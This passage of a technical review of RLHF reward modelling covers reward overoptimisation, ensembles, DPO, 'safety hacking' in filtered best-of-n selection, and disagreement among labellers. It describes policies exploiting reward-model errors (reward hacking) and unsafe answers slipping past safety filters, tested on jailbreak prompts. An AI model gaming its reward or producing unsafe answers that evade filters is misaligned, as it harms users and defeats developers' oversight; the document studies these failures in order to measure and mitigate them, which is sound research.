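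If reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain the fall that OpenAI measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model errs only on answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. The highest scores still go to middling answers with lucky errors, because very good answers are so rare. (The paper gives the limit of true quality among the top scores as 0. It should be 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but the conclusion is the same.)

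A bounded reward, such as OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which lies between 0 and 1, rules out the catastrophic case. But Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping extreme values can itself be a mistake when extremes matter. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no incentive to avoid huge losses. A safety score would have the same problem if it penalised the worst possible answer no more than a moderately bad one.

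### Low average error is not enough

Liu and colleagues point out that, even without heavy tails, a reward model that is accurate on average can be useless as an optimisation target, because optimisation can concentrate on the answers the model overrates.

Suppose ordinary answers are all worth 0 and the reward model scores them correctly. One kind of bad answer is worth −5, but the reward model scores it at +15. The starting policy gives this answer once in every 100,000 answers. The reward model's average error is 0.0002 points, and a test set of 10,000 comparisons would probably not contain the bad answer. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy multiplies the bad answer's odds by e^15, about 3.3 million, and so gives it 97% of the time. If a developer caps the KL divergence at 1 nat instead of using the penalty, the policy can still give the bad answer about 12% of the time.

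Guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between the trained policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times the data halves the gap. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of certain features of the answer and that the data cover those features well. The second assumption excludes cases like the one above. The paper warns that developers could underestimate the errors if they apply its guarantee to safety-critical uses without allowing for a wrongly specified reward.

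### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of OpenAI's experiment that used open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

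Averaging lets one faulty reward model decide which answer wins, while the two pessimistic rules prevent that. Suppose five reward models score one answer at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all five score a second answer at 2.5. The first answer wins on the average, 3.0 to 2.5, but loses on the lowest score, 1.9 to 2.5. It also loses when the variance is multiplied by a penalty weight of 0.5 and subtracted from the average. Its variance is about 4, so its score falls to about 1.0, while the second answer stays at 2.5.

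In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic rules did not overoptimise in these runs, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. Four or five reward models were enough for most of the benefit.

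Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used one network with three output layers, which also reduced overoptimisation in PPO. The proxy model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, where they found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training, like those of Coste and colleagues. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason why shared mistakes persist. Adding members averages out their independent errors, but if they share a bias, the policy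 converges on whatever the biased average favours.

Errors that the reward models share are the main concern for a safety score. If all five models learned from the same annotators that a certain kind of harmful answer is fine, their scores for it will be similar, and neither pessimistic rule will lower its score.

A reward model can also be trained to be pessimistic, meaning that it gives low scores where the data leave the reward uncertain. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for this that allows a policy to be trained on the scores without a KL penalty. The method's guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and also depends on how well the data cover the relevant policies.

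### Stopping early and refreshing the data

Stopping optimisation at the peak would avoid the fall. In the best-of-n example, stopping at d = 2.5 keeps the full gain of 1.25. Finding that point is hard, however. OpenAI's researchers could see the peak because they had a gold score. A developer working on safety would need an equivalent measure, such as fresh human labels at several stages of training.

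Another option is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, as Anthropic and Meta did. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, a single stage gives a true score of 5.4 and four stages give 8.2. The team didn't test this calculation. It assumes that a and b stay the same from one stage to the next and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for very short stages. Refreshing the data also doesn't reduce the noise that a reflects.

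Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, doubt that repeatedly updating a reward model reliably fixes its blind spots. They argue that the policy and its evaluator often end up with the same blind spots. This seems most likely when the same people label every round using the same instructions.

### The experiment repeated in 2026

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment with recent models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then looked for the value of n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked.

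The 2022 paper had found no clear law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on √M. One based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(log M) was clearly the better fit only for the larger proxies, trained on labels without noise. The pattern roughly held when the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

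They also proved an upper limit. No policy within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that the true scores are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know those scores. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise the limit, so the safe distance depends on the amount of data.

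Extra data raises the limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p at 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by only about 40%. The theorem limits only the gain, so it doesn't predict how far the true score falls if a developer optimises too far.

This is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to the models of 2022. But the gold standard was again a model, and the team reweighted or selected sampled answers without training any policies. They list tests with human preferences and policy training as next steps.

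Rewards computed by a program, such as a test that checks a sum, avoid errors in learned preferences but can still be poor proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that a program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with made-up reasoning as much as sound reasoning.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference data. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It turns round the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, to give the reward that a policy implies:

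r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can put this expression into the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy itself until it predicts people's choices.

The policy can still learn the wrong lessons from limited data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies with methods of this kind and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those in the dataset. With no proxy score to track, they used the policy's win rate in these comparisons as the true score. OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b·log d), fitted the win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence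 and win rate, but it didn't eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

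## A learned safety filter under heavier selection

OpenAI's overoptimisation experiment used a single score to choose between answers. Many systems add a separate safety model to reject unsafe answers before the reward model ranks the rest. But safety models sometimes let unsafe answers through, and *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that choosing the highest reward can make those answers far more common in what users see.

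Constrained best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt, discards those with a safety score below a cut-off, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If no answer passes, it returns nothing. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer has passed the filter but is unsafe.

Unlike overoptimisation, safety hacking can happen without the true reward falling, because the unsafe answer may be as helpful as the safe one it replaces.

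### Passing the filter, then winning

Safety hacking requires two failures, the first of which is that the filter passes an unsafe answer. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a safety filter, reports that it caught 93.1% of unsafe answers on an internal English test and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sampled answers are unsafe. A filter with these error rates would pass about 7 of them, along with 864 safe answers. Picking at random from the answers that pass would return an unsafe one 0.8% of the time.

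Sampling more answers wouldn't improve on that 0.8%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that when a scorer only accepts or rejects answers, wrongly accepted answers limit precision no matter how many are sampled. Wrongly rejected answers matter less, because sampling more makes up for them.

The second failure is that the reward model ranks an unsafe answer above every safe one that passed. Users will almost never see the 7 unsafe answers if the reward model ranks them near the bottom, but if it ranks them at the top, users will see one whenever the n samples include one.

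### The result on upper tails

The top of the reward scale matters most, because best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer. For any reward level t, let a(t) be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let u(t) be the same chance for an unsafe sample. Wachi and colleagues prove that

P(the returned answer is unsafe) ≥ (1 − a(t))ⁿ − (1 − a(t) − u(t))ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no safe answer both passes the filter and scores above t. The second is the chance that no answer, safe or unsafe, does both. The difference is therefore the chance that at least one unsafe answer does both and no safe answer does, in which case an unsafe answer must be selected.

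Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. If t is the highest safe score, a(t) is zero and u(t) is 0.01, so the bound becomes 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance of returning an unsafe answer rises from 1% with one sample to about 63% with 100 and 99% with 500, even though the filter's accuracy stays the same.

Unsafe answers don't have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. Suppose that at some reward level a developer expects 0.1 safe answers and 3 unsafe ones among the n samples. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at least 86%. In the limit, it approaches 100% if there is a level t, which may rise with n, such that

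n · a(t) → 0 and n · u(t) → ∞

The unsafe answers have the heavier upper tail, meaning that the expected number of safe answers above the level shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing.

This condition is easier to meet than the heavy tails required in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The reward errors can be normally distributed for both safe and unsafe answers, as long as they are more spread out for the unsafe ones. Kwa and colleagues' evidence that two reward models had light tails therefore doesn't rule out safety hacking.

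Both models can also be very accurate on average. In one of the paper's constructions, there are only two possible answers, equally good apart from safety. Suppose the unsafe one appears once in 1,000 samples, the filter gives it exactly the passing score of 0.95, and the reward model scores it at 0.1 and the safe answer at 0. The filter's root-mean-square error is then 0.03 and the reward model's is 0.003, but with 3,000 samples the system returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time. The unsafe answer's 0.1 lead in reward is enough because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

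### The toy experiment

Wachi and colleagues first simulated three kinds of answer. Safe answers that passed the filter made up 39% of samples and had a true reward of 0.8. Unsafe answers that passed made up 1% and had a true reward of 0.2. The filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe answers and 1.0 on the unsafe ones.

With one sample, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe, close to the 2.5% expected among answers that pass the filter. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. Among 8,192 samples, about 3,200 safe answers pass and only 82 unsafe ones do, but the best unsafe answer typically scores about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for the best safe one.

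Two further runs show that the spread of the errors caused this result. When the team gave both kinds of answer the same error spread of 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by n = 32. When it raised the spread for unsafe answers to 0.6, the unsafe share was 0.697 at n = 8,192. More samples can therefore make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on the reward model's errors.

### Two reward models behind one filter

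The main experiment used harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024) and two similar collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. After removing duplicates, the team had 714 prompts for testing and 179 for calibration. It sampled 256 answers for each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, passing those it estimated were at least 95% likely to be safe. A classifier from HarmBench then judged whether the answers that passed were safe.

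The first reward model was Beaver, the helpfulness model that Dai and colleagues trained for Safe RLHF. The second was Skywork, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on 26 million general preference pairs. Both ranked the same filtered answers. With n = 1 there is nothing to rank, so both start with 9.1% of answers unsafe.

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
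| Unsafe answers returned, n = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe answers returned, n = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Part where no safe answer had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Part where an unsafe answer outranked a safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. With more samples, the filter nearly always passed at least one safe answer, which removed most of the original 9.1%. With Beaver, however, the increase in unsafe answers that outranked safe ones was larger than this reduction. GPT-5 mini, which graded the chosen answers for both safety and usefulness, also gave lower marks as n grew, even though Beaver's scores kept rising.

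Beaver's behaviour makes sense because it learned only from helpfulness comparisons, in which a detailed harmful answer can beat a refusal. In related work on BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. The helpfulness score therefore offers no protection when the safety model misses a harmful answer.

Skywork's data covered safety as well, and the model scored 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a public test. Two reward models are too few to show that a good result on such a test predicts safe selection. Skywork still ranked an unsafe answer first in 5.3% of cases where a safe one was available. Its improvement up to 256 samples may not continue with more.

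The team repeated the Beaver run with another filter, Google's ShieldGemma, set to pass about the same share of answers. Unsafe selections rose from 12.1% at n = 1 to 14.8% at n = 256, a small increase given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The reasons for them changed more clearly. Cases with no safe answer available fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases where an unsafe answer was chosen over a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%. All these rates leave out prompts for which no answer passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, that was 14% of prompts at n = 1 and 1% at n = 256, so the larger samples also produced passing answers to prompts that had none at n = 1.

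### Filter accuracy and system safety

The comparison between Beaver and Skywork shows why a filter's average accuracy isn't enough to establish that the whole system is safe. The filter made identical decisions in both runs, so testing it alone would have given the same results. But the system returned unsafe answers about twice as often with Beaver as with Skywork.

Drawing more samples also raises the risk of returning an unsafe answer. With the error rates on Meta's model card, about 7 in 1,000 samples were unsafe answers that passed the filter. If those answers outscored all the safe ones, the system would return one 50% of the time with 100 samples and 97% of the time with 500. A developer who knows the filter's error rates at its pass line has therefore met the third test for a compliance measure only for the filter, not for the whole system.

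Testing the filter on more answers has limited value. A test of a thousand answers can miss a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, and in the worst case, where the reward model always scores such failures highest, best-of-1,000 would return one 95% of the time. A developer would therefore need to test the answers that the complete system returns, using the same reward model, value of n and mix of prompts as in deployment, and to test again if any of these changed.

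A robotics experiment on best-of-n selection supports the same conclusion. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm choose between candidate movements, using a physics simulator with deliberate errors to predict which were safe. They distinguish unsafe choices that the simulator predicted from those it missed. A weighted score, such as the one Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues use to penalize harm, can allow both kinds, while a hard filter allows only those the simulator missed.

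With a hard filter, unsafe choices were missed in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Some of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first 5 candidates passed, since the team left those out of the count. With a weighted score, however, the share of attempts that broke a safety constraint fell slightly, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75, across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error. With a perfect simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors prevented most of the possible improvement.

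### A classifier as the judge

The percentages in the language-model experiment also depend on the HarmBench classifier, which Wachi and colleagues say they don't treat as ground truth. An answer counted as safety hacking if Llama Guard labeled it safe and the HarmBench classifier labeled it unsafe. The experiment therefore counts disagreements between two learned models, so it misses harmful answers that both labeled safe and includes harmless ones that the HarmBench classifier wrongly labeled unsafe.

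Such errors may be common. *JailbreakBench* tested the classifier on 200 expert-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples from another test. Across all 300, the classifier agreed with the correct labels 78.3% of the time and flagged 26.8% of the harmless answers as harmful. Many of those false alarms were on harmless requests, which the safety-hacking experiment didn't use, so the false-alarm rate there could be lower. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that several safety judges, including this classifier and Llama Guard 3, were often close to chance on difficult answers that another judge had flagged. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) found only slight agreement between most pairs of harm classifiers, after correcting for chance.

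The 13.4% and 6.8% are therefore poor estimates of how often people would call the answers unsafe. The difference between them is more reliable, because both reward models ranked the same set of labelled answers. But if the HarmBench classifier tends to flag detailed but harmless answers, and Beaver tends to rank detailed answers highly, some of Beaver's apparent safety hacking could be classifier error. Human labels on a sample of the winning answers would help to check this.

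### Limiting concentration

One way to reduce safety hacking is to stop the system from relying so heavily on the highest reward. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and p the chance that the system returns an unsafe one. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the system's choices and a random pick from the answers that pass. Wachi and colleagues prove that

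|p − κ| ≤ √( D · κ · (1 − κ) )

With κ at 2.5%, as in the toy experiment, and D at 0.1, p can't exceed 7.4%, however many answers the system samples.

Their method for keeping D small, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips extreme rewards. It then draws one of the passing answers at random, using the weights

weight = max( 0, (clipped reward − λ) / β )

The developer chooses β, and the method sets λ so that the weights average 1. If four answers pass with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 1, the method returns the best answer 44% of the time instead of always. In the toy experiment, with rewards clipped to between 0 and 4 and β at 1, no weight can exceed 5. Unsafe answers can therefore make up at most 12.5% of what the system returns, five times their original 2.5%. The measured unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. Lowering β to 0.02 made the method behave more like ordinary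 best-of-n, and the unsafe rate at 8,192 samples rose to 15%.

Limiting the reward model's influence on selection hurts when the model ranks safe answers well. With Skywork and 256 samples, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain constrained best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues got modest, uneven results from a similar random selection method. It reduced safety violations from 9.5% to 7.2% under one kind of simulator error, but no single setting was best for every error and outcome.

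The guarantee also applies only to answers that the system samples independently and filters once. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search that uses earlier scores to guide later attempts could amplify the filter's errors more, but they didn't test this.

Even when D is zero, p equals κ, so the system still returns the filter's mistakes at the rate they pass. Limiting concentration can't identify which accepted answers are unsafe. Reducing κ requires a better filter or a language model that produces fewer unsafe answers.

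## One score for people who disagree

People who compare answers often disagree, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did. The Bradley-Terry formula treats this disagreement as random noise around a single true score. But careful people can also disagree because their needs or instructions differ, and a reward model normally gets no information about either.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was. In Anthropic's combined dataset, it includes the labeller's instructions, because the reward model is given the conversation and the answer but not whether the labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

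### How fitting a score counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a network that can give any answer any score.

To see why, write p(a, c) for the share of people who prefer answer a to answer c. When the loss is as low as it can go, every answer a satisfies

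sum of σ( r(a) − r(c) ) over the other answers c = sum of p(a, c) over the other answers c

The left side is the number of wins the formula predicts for answer a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

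| Answer | Preferred to the other two by | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% (over B), 51% (over C) | 1.02 | 0 |
| B | 49% (over A), 100% (over C) | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% (over A), 0% (over B) | 0.49 | −0.80 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A. The formula predicts from these scores that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do.

B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A beats B by 51 to 49. Including C puts B ahead, even though nobody prefers C to B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample.

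Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51% pretend to rank C above B, the totals become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, and their favourite wins. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to coordinate like this, but users who want to change a chatbot's behaviour might.

### Serious harm to a minority

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose giving answer X instead of answer Y benefits each of 90 people by 1 point and harms each of 10 others by 100 points. The average person loses 9.1 points. But 90% of people choose X, so X's fitted score is 2.2 higher than Y's. The gap in scores would be the same if each of the 10 people lost 1 point or a million.

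Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money.

Fitting the comparisons better can't solve this. Suppose answer X is worth 3 points more than answer Y to half of people and 1 point less to the other half. X is then better by 1 point on average. If X is instead worth 1 point more to the first half and 3 points less to the second, it is worse by 1 point on average. People's choices split 50–50 in both cases, so any method that uses only those choices must rank X and Y the same way in both, and that ranking will be wrong in at least one. Ratings of how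 much each answer helps or harms each person would distinguish the two cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores do rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. They point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because a small group with extreme views could otherwise dominate. For a safety score, though, the ten people who lose 100 points matter most.

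### Predicting a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that people prefer a to b is

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement in the labels rather than a shortage of data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily remove it.

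A developer can then rank answers by the bottom of the range instead of the middle. Suppose a safe answer has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a harmful but helpful one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The first percentile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below, is 0.30 for the safe answer and −0.83 for the harmful one, so the safe answer ranks higher despite its lower mean.

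The team tested this on Anthropic's comparisons. At first, reward models trained on the combined data could predict from the prompt which instruction the worker had followed, as Bai and colleagues had suspected of their own model. To hide the instruction, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite aim. The labels in the resulting data conflict more than those in Anthropic's original data, so the failure rates below don't apply to Anthropic's own reward model.

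The test set had 187 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Claude to prompts designed to get round their safety training. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
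| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same model, ranked by first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, ranked by first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result, 13.4%, is about half the ordinary model's rate on the same labels, but helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The improvement came entirely from using the first percentile, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when answers were ranked by mean score. The experiment shows which answers the reward models favoured, but the team didn't train a chatbot on the scores. It therefore didn't measure how often a chatbot would comply with harmful requests, or whether training would find harmful answers whose scores had a misleadingly narrow spread.

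The predicted spreads can also reveal that a dataset contains hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from disagreement about the same answer. With the first version of their method, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture of the two. With the second version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These figures are only useful for comparing datasets under the same version, because 0.53 describes the mixture under the first version and harmlessness labels alone under the second.

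Ranking by the first percentile penalises any answer that divides people, including a harmless one about politics. It also can't measure how badly the minority fares, because the model still learns only from people's choices between answers.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

Even with perfect data, a single number might not be able to express what a developer wants. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They meant a scalar reward, a single number, and held that it can represent several aims by weighting them. They regarded methods that keep the aims separate as solutions to special cases.

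Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a scalar reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with a single entry. They also point out that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose one policy scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 1, and a balanced policy scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to one, the balanced policy always gets 0.4 and one of the others gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy.

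However, that objection applies to weighted sums, and a scalar can combine aims in other ways. Multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, gives the balanced policy 0.16 and the others zero.

Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical case for keeping the aims separate, because people can then see which trade-off led to a bad outcome and adjust it. Their example is a self-driving car that has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. Its engineers probably aren't the right people to set that balance permanently, and with a single reward, the people who should review it couldn't see it.

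Precup and Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward, one that depends only on an agent's latest experience. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves the same for some risk-averse tasks, although Silver and colleagues had listed risk aversion among the things a scalar can represent. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show that at least one such task can be expressed if the reward can depend on more of the agent's history. This limit matters less in RLHF, where the reward model normally scores the answer as a whole.

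### A rule that no gain in helpfulness may buy a breach

A safety standard might forbid any breach, however helpful the answer. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and a developer subtracts 2 for any breach. Every compliant answer then scores at least 0, and every breach scores at most −1. A scalar score can therefore enforce the rule in choices between individual answers, provided that helpfulness has an upper limit and the developer can detect every breach.

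But training compares average rewards over many answers. If each breach carries a penalty of 2, and a change to the policy raises average helpfulness by 0.01 but adds one breach per 1,000 answers, the average reward rises by 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008, so training will favour the change. A penalty of 100 would prevent this, but training would still favour a change that brought the same gain in helpfulness with one extra breach per 20,000 answers. With any finite penalty, a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small enough increase in breaches.

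Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the rule as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. The axiom conflicts with continuity, one of the four conditions that someone's preferences must meet to be represented as maximising the average of a single number. Continuity requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is as attractive as the middling one. If only the bad outcome is critically unsafe, no such gamble exists, because any chance of that outcome makes the gamble worse than the middling one.

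They prove that representing these preferences requires two numbers, compared in order. The policy with the better chance of staying safe is preferred, and expected reward matters only in a tie. A limit on average cost, like the one in Safe RLHF, is a different kind of rule, but Bowling and colleagues show that it can also violate continuity.

Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about the literal rule, but it is too strict for a language model, which gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Two policies would hardly ever tie on safety, so helpfulness would hardly ever count. A usable standard needs a tolerance, such as one breach in 10,000 answers. Developers could still train on one number with a heavy penalty, but they would have to count breaches separately to check the tolerance. With a penalty of 2 per breach, an average reward of 0.8 could mean helpfulness of 0.8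 and no breaches, or helpfulness of 0.9 and breaches in 5% of answers.

### Other ways to count the votes

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use it to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. To show why the rule for combining preferences matters, they give an example in which 23 voters rank three options: 4 voters rank them A > B > C, 4 A > C > B, 9 B > C > A, 4 C > A > B, and 2 C > B > A.

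| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then repeat | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Use the majority for each pair, and break a cycle by dropping the narrowest one | B, C, A |

The three rules give three different winners. Under the assumptions of the Borda result, ordinary reward modelling would rank C first, even if nobody deliberately chose the Borda rule.

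Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking either lets one person dictate the outcome or fails at least one of three conditions. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of individual rankings, ranks one option above another when everyone prefers it, and ranks any two options without regard to the others. Borda count fails the last condition, which is why C could affect the order of A and B in the first example.

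Reward models can fail to respect even unanimous preferences. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, much like the last layer of a reward model. They prove that a model trained with the usual loss can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. It can also fail to produce the majority's ranking even when a weighted sum could represent that ranking.

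An example with three answers, each described by two features, illustrates their proof. Answer A has the values 2 and 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. Seven people in ten rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the rest rank them in reverse. Training on these rankings gives the first feature a weight of about 0.58 and the second a weight near zero.

Next, we add a close copy of each answer. The copy of C has values of −0.01 on the first feature and 0.005 on the second, and everyone prefers it to C. The majority prefers it because they care four times as much about the second feature as about the first, and the minority because they dislike the first feature. But the fitted weights barely change, so the copy scores about 0.006 below C. This mistake adds very little to the loss because the two scores are so close, and correcting it would make the model fit the larger dispute less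 well.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A network that can change its features has more freedom than their model, and earlier research found that the Bradley-Terry method respects unanimous preferences when scores can take any value. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) continued this line of work.

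Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids both failures. It favours answers that beat the most others by majority vote, but is limited to rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It would still favour the answer that seriously harms 10 people in 100, because the other 90 prefer it.

### Several scores instead of one

Developers can also preserve the disagreement by using several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions that matches the split among people, so that if 30% of people prefer one of two answers, about 30% of the functions score it higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, argues that social choice theory offers a wider range of ways to handle disagreement explicitly.

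A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group of people, but this needs much more data. If each reward model needs at least 2,000 comparisons, as in OpenAI's overoptimisation experiment, ten groups will need at least 20,000. Small groups would be the hardest to recruit. The developer would also have to record who belongs to which group, which could mean collecting sensitive information such as income or religion.

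To train one policy for everyone, the developer must combine the groups' scores into one. An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Using the lowest group score protects minorities better, but it lets any one group veto a response.

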